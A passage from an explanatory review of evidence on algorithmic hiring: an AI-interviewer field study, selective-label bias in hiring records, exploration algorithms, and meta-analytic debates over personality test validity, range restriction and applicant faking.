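| Stayed at least a month, among those who started | 82% | 82% |

The first three rows are shares of all applicants assigned to each group, and they give the study's main results of 12 percent more offers, 18 percent more job starts and 17 percent more people still employed after a month. The last row is calculated from the study's counts (626 of 763, and 2,172 of 2,653). Once people had started work, the two groups were about equally likely to last a month. The whole increase in the number still employed after a month came from more people getting offers and a larger share of them starting work.

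In the 2025 paper, candidates interviewed by AI were 6 percent more likely to stay for 30 days, a figure calculated among everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started the job. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes the figure as covering only those who started.

Most of these outcomes don't measure job performance. An offer reflects a recruiter's judgment, and starting the job also depends on background and medical checks and on whether the person shows up. In both groups, nearly 59 percent of those who left after starting did so voluntarily, mainly for another job, study or family reasons. The employer initiated the other departures, mostly over absences or failed performance checks, so these are closer to a record of poor work.

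The latest version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, notes that only some of the hires had performance records and that the three measures covered different sets of workers and months. Within those records, the differences were neither statistically significant nor large enough to matter economically.

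That is mildly good news for the AI interviewer. A company that makes more offers from the same pool would normally expect the average hire to get a little worse, and this apparently didn't happen. But it is evidence of no visible harm to performance, not of better workers. (After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, along with a renewed research partnership.)

### Output and sales

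Output records come closer to measuring performance, and they work best in jobs like those in *Discretion in Hiring*, where each worker did essentially one task, alone, and nobody's pace directly affected anyone else's. Counting completed tasks is a fair way to compare two people in such a job, although it leaves out the quality of the work.

Even then, the count depends on the employer's training and tools. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied call-centre agents at a financial services company that introduced an AI tool to guide their training. The time agents spent on each call fell by 10 percent, enough for about 11 percent more calls an hour. If the company trained a hiring model on call counts from before and after the change, people who worked there later would look like better hires. An analyst can fix this by comparing workers only with others from the same period, if the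 company recorded when it introduced the tool.

Sales figures depend on territory and prices, and they measure performance only in the sales job. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) examines whether good salespeople become good managers, using sales records from 131 companies. The Peter principle is the idea that organisations promote people who succeed in their current job until they reach one they do badly.

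Benson, Li and Shue found that better salespeople were more likely to become sales managers. They judged managers by estimating how much each one raised or lowered subordinates' sales. Among those promoted, twice the sales before promotion was associated with a drop of about 7.5 percent in subordinates' sales. Experience of working with colleagues on shared sales was a better predictor of good management than a salesperson's own earlier sales.

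The comparison includes only people whom the companies promoted, so it doesn't show that selling well makes people bad at managing. Someone with mediocre sales probably got promoted only if senior managers saw other strengths, while a star seller could get promoted on sales alone. That would make the mediocre sellers better managers on average within the promoted group, even if sales and managerial talent were unrelated among salespeople in general. The result does show that these companies gave sales more weight than they would have if they had only wanted the best managers. They may have done so because the prospect of promotion encourages people to sell.

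### Promotion and ratings of potential

A model trained on promotions learns what management has rewarded. At the companies in the sales study, it would favor strong sellers. That might suit an employer hiring salespeople, but it would be a poor way to find future managers.

Many companies also ask supervisors to rate employees' potential, meaning how well they are likely to do in a more senior job. Benson, Li and Shue examined these ratings in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, using records on 29,809 management-track employees of a large retail chain. Women received higher ratings than men for current performance but lower ratings for potential. The difference in potential ratings accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the gender gap in promotion rates.

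Accuracy doesn't appear to justify women's lower ratings of potential, because women went on to outperform men who had received the same potential rating. Even then, their next potential ratings stayed low. Performance ratings can be biased too, but a general prejudice against women would have lowered their later performance ratings and made this pattern harder to find.

An employer that used promotions or ratings of potential as labels would therefore risk training the model to repeat the mistake. Leaving gender out of the features would not reliably prevent this, because other features, such as career breaks or previous job titles, may correlate with gender.

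### The people with no record

The promotion study has data on how workers perform as managers only for those who became managers. Hiring records have the same selective labels problem on a much larger scale. An example with invented numbers is the easiest way to see how large an error it can cause.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the parcel company, half of them with warehouse experience. Recruiters set a fairly low bar for the experienced applicants and hire 200 of them. They hire only 20 of the inexperienced applicants, all of whom were unusually impressive at interview, and nobody records why.

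| | Experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Hired | 200 | 20 |
| Hired and did well | 120 | 15 |
| Success rate among hires | 60% | 75% |
| Success rate if the company had hired everyone | 50% | 40% |

The company can't see the last row. A model trained on the hires will rate inexperienced applicants as the better choice, with a 75 percent chance of success. If the company trusts the model, drops the interviews and hires 100 inexperienced applicants at random, it will get about 40 good workers instead of the 75 it expects.

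Testing the model on records held back from training would not reveal the error, because those records also cover only people the recruiters hired. Adding more such records would not help either. From the company's data alone, the true success rate for inexperienced applicants could be anywhere from 3 percent, if all 480 rejected applicants would have failed, to 99 percent, if all would have succeeded.

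*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns against treating unobserved outcomes as negative, which would happen here if everyone the company rejected were counted as a failure. In the example, the success rates would become 24 percent for experienced applicants (120 of 500) and 3 percent for inexperienced ones (15 of 500). Most of that difference comes from how often recruiters hired each group, so the model would largely be learning to copy the recruiters.

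New hiring records reveal some of these errors but not others. If the model overrates inexperienced applicants, the company hires more of them and soon sees that they do worse than predicted. But suppose that half of all inexperienced applicants would do well, and that by bad luck only 7 of the 20 hired had done so. The model would underrate the group, and the company would stop hiring from it and get no new records that could reveal the error.

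### Hiring in order to learn

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) address this problem with an algorithm for choosing which applicants for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company to interview. An ordinary model picks the applicants with the highest predicted success, but this one adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it sometimes picks people whose prospects are unclear because the company has seen few applicants like them. It then uses the outcomes to improve later predictions.

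In the parcel example, the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points for the experienced group and 10 for the inexperienced group, so the bonus for inexperienced applicants would be roughly three times as large. As the company hired more of them, the bonus would shrink and the predictions would depend increasingly on how those hires had performed.

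The researchers tested their algorithm on past applications, which record no outcome for applicants who never got an interview. One of their solutions uses differences in leniency among the people who screen applications. If applicants are assigned to screeners at random, the screeners see similar applicants on average.

If a strict screener passes 10 of 100 applicants to interview and 3 get hired, while a lenient screener passes 20 of 100 and 5 get hired, the lenient screener's 10 extra interviews produced 2 extra hires. Applicants near the borderline therefore have about a 20 percent chance of being hired. Researchers can then check whether borderline applicants with high scores from an algorithm do better than those with low scores. They cannot use this method to assess applicants whom even the most lenient screener would reject.

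The exploring algorithm chose a more diverse group of applicants than the company's own screening did, and those applicants were more likely to be hired. Conventional machine learning also raised the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

"Success" here mainly means that the applicant was hired. That is a sensible goal for a tool that decides whom to interview, because interviews take time. But if the company's interviewers consistently misjudge some applicants, exploring will help the algorithm predict those misjudgments more accurately.

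Going further would require records of actual work, which company files supply for the people who were hired. These records cover real jobs with real pay at stake, often for tens of thousands of workers, which no laboratory study can match. The most direct way to learn how rejected applicants would perform is to hire a few at random from among those the model would reject. If the parcel company did this with 50 inexperienced applicants, it could estimate their success rate to within about 14 percentage points either way, enough to distinguish 40 percent from 75 percent. It would also have to employ perhaps 30 people who did the job badly, which is presumably why so few companies try it.

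## How strongly personality traits predict job performance

Records from one company can't show whether a personality trait predicts good work in general, so psychologists pool studies from many employers in meta-analyses. In these analyses, conscientiousness is the strongest predictor among the Big Five, with a correlation of about .2 between the trait and job performance. Most large estimates since 1991 have been close to that number, although researchers still disagree about how to calculate it.

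### How researchers pool the studies

Suppose the parcel company gives 200 of its workers a conscientiousness questionnaire and correlates their scores with their supervisors' ratings. If the correlation among all such workers is .15, a sample of that size could easily produce anything from .01 to .29 by chance, so a single study like this can barely distinguish a useless questionnaire from a fairly good one.

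In a validity meta-analysis, researchers collect as many such studies as possible, including unpublished ones from employers and test publishers. They average the correlations, usually giving larger studies more weight. They then correct the average for errors that make it too low, mainly unreliable ratings and range restriction.

Pooling studies reduces chance error but doesn't remove bias in which studies are available. If publishers tend to withhold disappointing results, the average will be too high no matter how many studies it includes. In *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, Kepes and McDaniel used sensitivity analyses, which check how much a result changes when the data or method changes, and concluded that the usual estimates for conscientiousness are too high.

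### The estimates since 1991

Barrick and Mount's 1991 meta-analysis helped revive interest in personality tests for hiring. It found an average observed correlation of .13 between conscientiousness and job performance, which rose to .22 after correction. Many of the questionnaires were older than the Big Five, so judges had to sort their scales into the five traits. In 2000 Hurtz and Donovan repeated the analysis using only questionnaires designed to measure the Big Five. The observed correlation was slightly higher, at .14, but the corrected figure was again .22.

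The broadest synthesis so far, Zell and Lesick's *Big five personality traits and performance* (2022), combined 54 meta-analyses of performance at work and in education. It reports correlations with job performance of .20 for conscientiousness, .15 for emotional stability and .14 for extraversion. Meta-analyses often include the same studies, so the 54 results are not fully independent.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) averaged three meta-analyses that had few studies in common: Barrick et al. (2001), Salgado (2003), and Judge et al.'s (2013) analysis of facets.

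| Trait | Barrick and colleagues, observed | Judge et al., observed | Sackett and colleagues, observed | Sackett and colleagues, corrected | Zell and Lesick, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .12 | .21 | .16 | .21 | .20 |
| Extraversion | .06 | .16 | .08 | .11 | .14 |
| Agreeableness | .06 | .13 | .08 | .10 | – |
| Emotional stability | .06 | .08 | .07 | .09 | .15 |
| Openness | .03 | .06 | .04 | .06 | – |

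(Zell and Lesick's figures for agreeableness and openness, .10 and .13, cover academic as well as job performance, so the table leaves them out.)

The fifth column corrects only for unreliable performance ratings. Its .21 for conscientiousness comes from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the 2022 paper, which reported .19. People still quote .19, but a weighted average of the 2022 paper's inputs is about .205, so .21 looks right.

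The uncorrected results differ more than the similar headline numbers do. For conscientiousness, Barrick and colleagues observed a correlation of .12 and Judge et al. observed .21. One possible reason is that Judge et al. built each trait up from its narrower facets instead of using a single broad score. Whatever the reason, the choice of studies to average matters at least as much for this trait as the choice of correction.

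### What the correction for unreliable ratings does

An observed correlation of .15 becomes .21 if supervisors' ratings have a reliability of .52, and .19 if the reliability is .65, the newer estimate from agreement studies. Sackett and colleagues chose .60, partly because most validation studies cover simpler jobs, where supervisors agree more, and partly to err on the low side. Using .52 instead would raise their estimates for all selection methods by about .02 on average.

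The size of the correction also depends on the kind of reliability used. Judge et al. used internal consistency, which measures how well one supervisor's answers to several questions agree with each other. It averaged .82, which raises the observed .21 to .23, while an interrater reliability of .60 raises it to .27. The larger correction makes more sense if the aim is to remove the individual supervisor's opinions, since a supervisor can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with everybody else.

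Some meta-analyses, including Barrick and Mount's, also correct for unreliability in the questionnaire. The corrected figure estimates how strongly the trait itself relates to performance, which is useful for theory. Employers have to hire with the questionnaire as it is, including its errors, so they should use estimates without this correction.

### The dispute over range restriction

Imagine that the parcel company hires the half of its applicants who score highest on a questionnaire. The hires' scores then vary much less than the applicants' did, with a standard deviation about 60 percent as large. Because the hires are so alike on the trait, it will correlate less strongly with their performance than it would have among all the applicants. The simplest correction is:

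corrected correlation = *U* × *r* / √(1 + *r*² × (*U*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among the hires and *U* is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the hires'. In this example *U* is 1.67, and a correlation of .20 among the hires becomes .32.

In most validation studies, a company instead hires people by some other method, such as an interview, and later gives its current employees the questionnaire just for the study. The interview narrows the range of questionnaire scores only to the extent that it measures the same trait. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues found between different selection methods was about .50. They calculated that even with a correlation that high, and only 30 percent of applicants hired, the hires' scores would vary about 90 percent as much as the applicants'. Correcting for the narrower range would then raise a correlation of .20 only to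 about .22.

About 80 percent of the studies in these meta-analyses tested current employees. Such studies have no applicant scores, so meta-analysts usually took *U* from the few studies that had them, often ones where the employer had hired on the test. They then applied the resulting large correction to all the studies. In one European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests, where 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees, correcting for unreliable ratings raised the average correlation from .29 to .40, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .62. Sackett and colleagues kept the .40 estimate, without the correction for range restriction.

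They made no correction for restriction where they had no trustworthy information about it, because they judged a small underestimate better than a large overestimate. The table compares some of their results with Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, which had been the standard reference. The last column gives the range that should contain the middle 80 percent of workplaces.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Middle 80% of workplaces |
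|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 |
| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 | .05 to .57 |
| Conscientiousness | .31 | .21 | .02 to .40 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .39 |

(In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers by fixed rules.)

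Cognitive ability may now predict job performance even less well. The 2023 article cites a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century that found a correlation of .23, about the same as for conscientiousness. Those researchers suggest that the drop is because the older data came mostly from manufacturing jobs, and because employers now expect more teamwork, which depends less on cognitive ability.

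The estimated validity of conscientiousness fell because newer meta-analyses report lower values. Unlike the fall for cognitive ability, this has little to do with range restriction. Validity also varies widely across workplaces, which is probably a more serious problem for an employer than the lower average, since the questionnaire could predict performance fairly well in one company and hardly at all in another.

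Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argued that range restriction among current employees can be much more severe than this. They argued that the criteria a company originally used to hire people could plausibly correlate as highly as .90 with the later test, and that hiring 30 percent of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also argued that the revised estimates rely on a formula that understates the effect of range restriction.

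In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues replied that such settings exist but are unlikely to account for most of the studies. They also said that they do not oppose correcting for range restriction in general, and would do so whenever a study provides the necessary information.

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) makes a related argument, that studies of current employees do not really differ from studies that follow people over time. It quotes a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues, which found roughly equal correlations in both. In *A reply to commentaries*, Sackett and colleagues pointed out that the quoted sentence also reports lower correlations when the employer had used the test to hire. For cognitive ability tests, the average correlations were .34 among current employees, .30 in follow-up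 studies where the test played no part in hiring, and .26 where it did. That pattern supports Sackett and colleagues, since range restriction should be greatest where employers used the test to hire.

Still, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) fairly object in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* that the 2022 paper did not measure restriction in actual studies of current employees for each selection method. Its case rests mostly on formulas and plausibility. The reply does offer data from about 38,000 people who took a government ability test, where the estimated spread among applicants was only 6 percent larger than among employees. This is useful evidence about that test, but not about interviews or personality questionnaires.

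Even if the critics are entirely right, the estimates for the Big Five rise only slightly, while the estimate for cognitive ability rises much more. Oh, Mendoza and Le themselves report that employees' scores typically vary about 90 percent as much as applicants' scores on personality tests, and about 70 percent as much on cognitive ability tests. Putting these numbers into the formula above raises the estimate for conscientiousness from .21 to .23 and the estimate for cognitive ability from .31 to .42. A more aggressive formula for indirect restriction gives about .24 for conscientiousness, assuming the questionnaire has a reliability of .80.

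Researchers still disagree about these estimates. Schmidt, Shaffer and Oh (2008), in *Increased Accuracy for Range Restriction Corrections*, argued that better corrections make selection methods look more valid than previously thought. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the revised ranking compares some figures corrected for range restriction with others that are not. They also object to ranking traits against methods, because a method such as an interview can be used to measure a trait such as conscientiousness.

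Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these complaints are unrelated to the principle of conservative estimation. Le, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection*, propose a new way to correct for range restriction when a key figure about performance ratings is missing, and test it on simulated data. Bobko and colleagues are right that small differences in the ranking mean little, but only a very large correction would bring conscientiousness close to structured interviews, and neither side has proposed one.

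### What a correlation of .20 means for hiring

A correlation of .20 means that conscientiousness scores account for 4 percent (.20 squared) of the variance in performance. If both scores and performance follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people who score in the top half will be above-average performers, compared with about 44 of every 100 in the bottom half. For a structured interview with a correlation of .42, about 64 of every 100 high scorers would be above average.

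The questionnaire is more useful than the 4 percent suggests, because the average gain from hiring high scorers is proportional to the correlation, not to its square. A correlation of .20 therefore gives a fifth of the gain that a perfect test would. If the parcel company hired the top-scoring 10 percent of its applicants, the average hire would perform about .35 of a standard deviation above the average applicant, or at roughly the 64th percentile. With a perfect test, the average hire would be at the 96th percentile.

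Using a personality trait to predict job performance may well be worthwhile for a company that hires thousands of people with a cheap questionnaire. But it is a poor basis for a confident judgment about any one applicant, and a report that labels someone a "low performer" because of one trait will very often be wrong.

The company would also find the benefit hard to see in its own records, because the .20 correlation is corrected for unreliable ratings. The correlation with one supervisor's actual ratings would be nearer .16, and about 55 of 100 high scorers would be rated above average. Most of the evidence also comes from current employees, and Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025) report in *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings* that how well the tests predict performance depends on the setting.

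An algorithm can use all five traits together. Based on the revised figures, the best combination of traits would correlate with job performance at about .28 if the traits were unrelated to each other. The traits overlap somewhat, so the real correlation is probably lower.

Adding conscientiousness to a set of good tests may achieve even less. In the 2023 article, Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for combining it with cognitive ability, structured interviews, integrity tests, situational judgment tests (which ask what one should or would do in a work situation) and biodata (questions about a person's past). Conscientiousness got a weight of −.04, compared with .39 for the interview and .28 for the integrity test, because the other five measures already captured nearly all of its predictive value. The weights depend on correlations taken from different meta-analyses, so the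 exact values could easily shift, but the overlap with integrity tests is not surprising.

An employer might still prefer a personality questionnaire because it tends to produce smaller differences between groups. In the 2022 tables, Black people scored on average .07 of a standard deviation higher than white people on conscientiousness and .79 lower on cognitive ability.

### Other traits and better questionnaires

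The HEXACO model, an alternative to the Big Five, has six personality traits. The extra trait is honesty-humility, which runs from sincere and fair to greedy and manipulative. In *Personality and job performance*, Pletzer and Abrahams (2025) reviewed research on the Big Five, HEXACO and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They concluded that the HEXACO traits explain more of the variance in job performance than either of the other two sets, though conscientiousness remains the strongest single predictor.

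They also found that personality predicts counterproductive behaviour best, citizenship behaviour next best and task performance least well. This fits the company records, where using a personality test reduced firings for causes such as theft, while scores on another vendor's test were unrelated to output per hour among the people hired. An employer therefore has more reason to measure personality if it wants to reduce theft than if it wants parcels sorted faster. How strongly a trait appears to predict performance also depends on how much weight the label gives to each kind of behaviour.

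Integrity tests target counterproductive behaviour more directly, with questions about honesty and attitudes to theft. The revised estimate of .31 makes them look clearly better than conscientiousness, but it is the average of two meta-analyses that, after suitable corrections, give .44 and .18, so neither directly supports it. Each covers about 7,000 job applicants whose performance researchers measured later. The gap between the two results is still unexplained. Sackett and Schmitt tried to explain it in 2012 but could not, partly because neither meta-analysis reported enough detail for outsiders to re-examine the data.

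Machine learning might also improve prediction, since it can find patterns that an ordinary correlation misses. *Revisiting the Nature and Strength of the Personality Job Performance Relations*, a study by In-Sue Oh and colleagues that Fox School of Business (2026) summarises, tested this on 1,190 employees of one pharmaceutical company. Models that allow for curves and interactions predicted performance slightly better than traditional linear ones, particularly when they used narrow facets instead of the five broad traits. The benefit of conscientiousness levelled off, so extremely conscientious people did no better than very conscientious ones. The study covers only one company, but the small gain gives reason to doubt that a more sophisticated algorithm will predict much better from the same questionnaire.

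Changing the questions may help more. Most personality questionnaires ask how people behave in general, but someone can be tidy at work and messy at home. A meta-analysis by Shaffer and Postlethwaite looked at questionnaires that ask about behaviour at work, sometimes just by adding "at work" to each statement. The figures below are revised estimates from Sackett and colleagues, corrected only for unreliable ratings.

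| Trait | Questionnaires overall | Work-specific questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .21 | .25 |
| Emotional stability | .09 | .23 |
| Extraversion | .11 | .21 |
| Agreeableness | .10 | .19 |
| Openness | .06 | .12 |

That is a large gain from adding a couple of words, at least for the four traits other than conscientiousness. But it rests on much less evidence, with 14 to 22 studies and at most about 3,500 people per trait, compared with more than 115,000 people for the overall conscientiousness figure. *Consequences of adding context in personality assessment* (2025) also cautions that the benefits may vary by trait.

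Forced-choice questionnaires make people choose between statements that sound equally flattering, such as "I finish what I start" and "I get on with almost everyone". *A meta-analysis of the relationship between cognitive intelligence and the big five* (Martínez, Lado and colleagues, 2025) reports corrected correlations between conscientiousness and job performance of .38 to .39 for one such format, compared with .23 to .26 for ordinary questionnaires. The paper recommends a "quasi-ipsative" format, in which a high score on one trait only partly comes at the expense of the others. In a purely ipsative format, everyone's scores add up to the same total, so a person can't score high on everything.

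If those figures hold up, the choice of format matters far more for personality than the range-restriction dispute does. The gap between .39 and .26 is only approximate, because the meta-analyses did not all make the same corrections. Salgado, one of the four researchers, also co-wrote much of the earlier work that favours the format. A separate meta-analysis by Fisher and colleagues found .38, which supports the higher figure, but it covered only 613 people in 11 studies.

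Personality scores can come from observers as well as from self-ratings. A former colleague may judge someone's reliability better than that person does, or may simply know a different side of them. Wihler et al. separate what self-ratings and observers' ratings have in common from what is specific to each rater, and relate both parts to performance. This separation is important because a supervisor who likes someone may rate both the person's conscientiousness and their work highly. The two ratings will then correlate even if the trait doesn't affect the work, so a fair test needs different people to rate personality and performance.

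### Performance according to supervisors

Nearly all of these estimates rely on supervisors' ratings of job performance. In their reply to commentaries, Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings dominate the meta-analyses of selection methods. They also acknowledge that critics may be right that the ratings are deficient and that little is known about what they measure. Two of those critics, Cucina and Hayes, note that cognitive ability predicts handgun marksmanship better than it predicts supervisors' overall ratings.

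The ratings may measure different things in different studies. Studies of cognitive ability have mostly asked supervisors about task performance, while studies of assessment centres, which use set work exercises, have used a broader idea of performance. In separate meta-analyses, ability tests predicted performance better than assessment centres did (.51 against .37). But when Sackett and two colleagues looked only at studies that gave both tests to the same people and used the same performance measure for both, assessment centres predicted it better (.44 against .22). A comparison between conscientiousness and another predictor could be misleading for the same reason, unless it uses the same workers and the same ratings.

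The meta-analysis would not remove a bias that supervisors share. At the earlier hypothetical company, where shared reputations affect every supervisor's ratings, conscientiousness could correlate with ratings at .16 for two different reasons. It could correlate with performance at .25 and have no relation to reputation, or it could correlate with performance at only .10 and with reputation at .28, perhaps because supervisors think well of tidy employees. The usual correction, with a reliability of .52, gives .22 in both cases, and adding more studies with the same bias would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to the true correlation.

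## Whether trait results hold for real applicants and particular jobs

The average correlation of about .20 between conscientiousness and job performance comes mostly from studies of people who already had the job. Employers want to apply it to applicants, often for work that no study covered. A result has external validity if it holds for people, jobs and conditions other than the ones researchers studied. Johnson and Schneider think personality tests have less external validity than cognitive ability tests, because the validity of personality tests varies widely between studies and depends on the situation.

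### Applicants and current employees

Current employees got through the company's selection and then stayed, and their answers to a research questionnaire usually have no consequences for them.

Some workers' traits may also have changed since they applied. Suppose a new worker at the parcel company does well, is praised for it, and becomes calmer and more confident over the next two years. His emotional stability score will then match his good ratings, but the same test when he applied would not have predicted them. Holman and Hughes (2021), in *Transactions between Big-5 personality traits and job characteristics across 20 years*, examine how traits and jobs affect each other and note that few studies have followed both over time.

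Loy and colleagues compared the validity of personality tests in low-stakes settings, where the answers had no effect on anybody's job, and high-stakes settings, such as applicant testing. Average validity was .17 in low-stakes settings (20 samples) and .13 in high-stakes settings (215 samples). The gap was much wider in matched studies, where validity was .27 in low-stakes settings and .12 in high-stakes settings. Loy and colleagues conclude that faking substantially reduces validity.

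Faking may not be the only cause. Some employers in the high-stakes studies may have used the test to hire, in which case range restriction could explain much of the drop from .17 to .13. The 56 percent drop in the matched studies is much harder to explain that way.

*Are We Getting Fooled Again?* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007) describes two meta-analyses from the 1990s that disagreed about whether validity is higher for applicants or employees. Tett and colleagues found higher validity for applicants (.20, against .15 for employees), while Hough found lower validity for applicants (.06 against .09). Tett also worked on the 2025 analysis, so its finding of lower validity among applicants can't be attributed to researchers who had always found that.

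Some contrary evidence comes from outside employment. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* reports no significant difference between existing customers and applicants at two financial institutions, with nearly 3,000 people in each sample. But the study was of customers, not workers, and did not use job performance as its outcome.

### How applicants present themselves

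Most applicants can guess which answer an employer wants to a personality test item such as "I am always prepared". *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. If scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant is at about the 67th percentile of non-applicants for conscientiousness. The pattern differed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate the traits they think the job needs.

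These studies compared different people, so some of the gap could reflect real differences between them. *Do applicants fake?* describes a better design, in which researchers asked people who had applied for a job to retake the same questionnaire honestly. The study found that a significant number had raised their scores when applying. Hu and Connelly (2021) pooled studies of this type in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, and ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) describes the effects they found as moderate.

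Real applicants also seem to fake less than they could. *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007) reports a review of 112 articles on faking, which found that people told to fake raised their scores much more than real applicants did.

Dipboye, one of the article's co-authors, suspects that outright lying is a small part of the problem with flattering answers. He points out that some people lack insight into themselves and others describe the person they hope to become. Someone who has never led a team may sincerely agree with "I am a leader". A sincere but mistaken answer harms an employer's prediction as much as a dishonest one.

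### How faking changes who gets hired

If faking added the same amount to every applicant's score, the ranking would stay the same and faking would do no harm. Hollenbeck, another co-author, suggested that faking may work roughly like this. Tett and Christiansen replied that faking can't raise all scores equally, because people low on a trait have more to gain than people already near the top of the scale.

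An invented example shows how much it matters whether all applicants exaggerate equally. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the parcel company, which hires the 100 with the highest conscientiousness scores. If everyone answered honestly, scores would correlate .20 with job performance. In one version, every applicant exaggerates enough to raise their score by .45 standard deviations. In the other, 30 percent raise their scores by 1.5 standard deviations and the rest answer honestly, so the average increase is the same. The example assumes exaggeration is unrelated to both conscientiousness and job performance.

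| | Everyone honest | Everyone adds .45 | 30% add 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with performance | .20 | .20 | .16 |
| Hires who would also get the job if everyone were honest | 100 | 100 | 44 |
| Average hire's performance, in standard deviations above the average applicant | .35 | .35 | .27 |

In the last version, the correlation falls only a little, but more than half of the honest top 100 lose their places, and about 86 of the 100 people hired are exaggerators. If the company hired the top half of its applicants, exaggerators would make up about 52 percent of the hires. In research cited by Morgeson and colleagues, faking also had a larger effect on who got hired when employers took a smaller share of applicants from the top of the list.

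The example also helps explain why researchers disagreed for so long about whether faking affects validity. Of the 18 studies in the review of 112 articles that examined the question, eight found an effect and ten did not. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of .20 from one of .16 requires about 12,000 people in each group, far more than ordinary studies have. The nearly even split is therefore weak evidence that faking is harmless.

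Faking might even improve prediction if it takes skills that the job also needs. ITB Academic Tests mentions the skill of working out what others expect and adapting to it, which could well help a salesperson. But a worker who is good at telling people what they want to hear may also charm a supervisor into giving high ratings, in which case the test would predict the ratings but not how well the person does the job.

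The five traits may also be harder to tell apart in applicants' answers. In a 1993 study by Schmit and Ryan, the traits were almost unrelated in students' answers, with an average correlation of .01. The same five traits didn't fit applicants' answers, and the factors that did fit had an average correlation of .34. The largest factor combined items from four scales into something like an "ideal applicant". On the revised figures, the best combination of five unrelated traits would correlate with job performance at about .28. If every pair of traits instead correlated at .34, the combination would reach only about .22, hardly better than conscientiousness alone.

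Attempts to identify fakers and adjust their scores have mostly had disappointing results. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025), a review of recent research, concludes that faking makes the tests less valid but still useful for prediction. Forced-choice formats, warnings and games may reduce faking, though many have practical or measurement drawbacks.

### The 2007 dispute over personality tests

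The article by Morgeson and colleagues grew out of a 2004 panel discussion among five former editors of the field's two main journals. The panel was supposed to be about faking, but most of the editors thought low validity was a bigger problem. Across 12 meta-analyses, the median correlation between personality measures and job proficiency was .10 before correction and .18 after. For cognitive ability tests, the medians were .20 and .40. The editors recommended that employers reconsider using published self-report questionnaires to select people, and that researchers look for other ways to measure personality.

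Two groups of personality researchers replied that year. Their replies differed from each other as well as from the original article, as Morgeson and colleagues noted in their response:

| | Morgeson and colleagues | Ones, Dilchert, Viswesvaran and Judge | Tett and Christiansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does faking do much harm to validity? | Probably not, and the validity is low anyway | No | More than Ones and her co-authors allow |
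| Which figures matter most? | Uncorrected correlations with job performance | Corrected correlations, with several traits combined | Correlations for traits chosen to suit the job |
| Should employers use the tests? | Many published ones probably not | Yes, since even .20 brings substantial gains | Yes, with traits that are relevant to the job |

Ones and her co-authors combined all five traits. The editors read the results as showing that the best combination explained about 7 percent of the variance in overall performance. The two sides largely agreed about the raw correlations, and much of their argument was about whether such a number is large enough.

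Tett and Christiansen objected that an average across jobs can hide validity. If agreeableness correlated with performance at .15 among nurses and −.15 among debt collectors, the average would be zero, even though the trait predicted performance in both jobs. Averaging the absolute values of the correlations avoids this problem, but it makes chance variation look like validity. Even if a trait is unrelated to performance, studies of 100 people each will give an average absolute correlation of about .08.

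The editors answered that researchers must say which traits they expect to matter, and in which direction, before looking at the data. That seems right, and in 2007 there was little evidence from studies that had done this.

The editors also wanted employers to rely only on studies that tested real applicants and measured their performance later. Schmitt, one of the five, cited integrity tests as an example. Their average validity in a large meta-analysis was .37, but many of the studies compared people's answers about dishonesty with their own admissions of theft. In the seven studies that tested applicants and used an outside record of theft, the average was .09, or .13 after correction. The measure of performance can matter just as much for conscientiousness, which correlated with altruism at work at about .45 when employees rated their own altruism but only .04 when other people did.

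The editors argued that personality tests predict job performance much less well than cognitive ability tests. That argument is weaker now, because the estimated validity of cognitive ability tests has since been revised from .51 to .31. Their point that uncorrected correlations for personality are low has held up better, although Judge et al. later observed a correlation of .21 for conscientiousness.

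### Differences between occupations

A sociable person working alone on a warehouse night shift has few chances to be sociable. In psychology, trait activation is the idea that a trait affects behaviour only when the situation calls for it. Pletzer and Abrahams argue that considering the situation can therefore improve predictions of performance.

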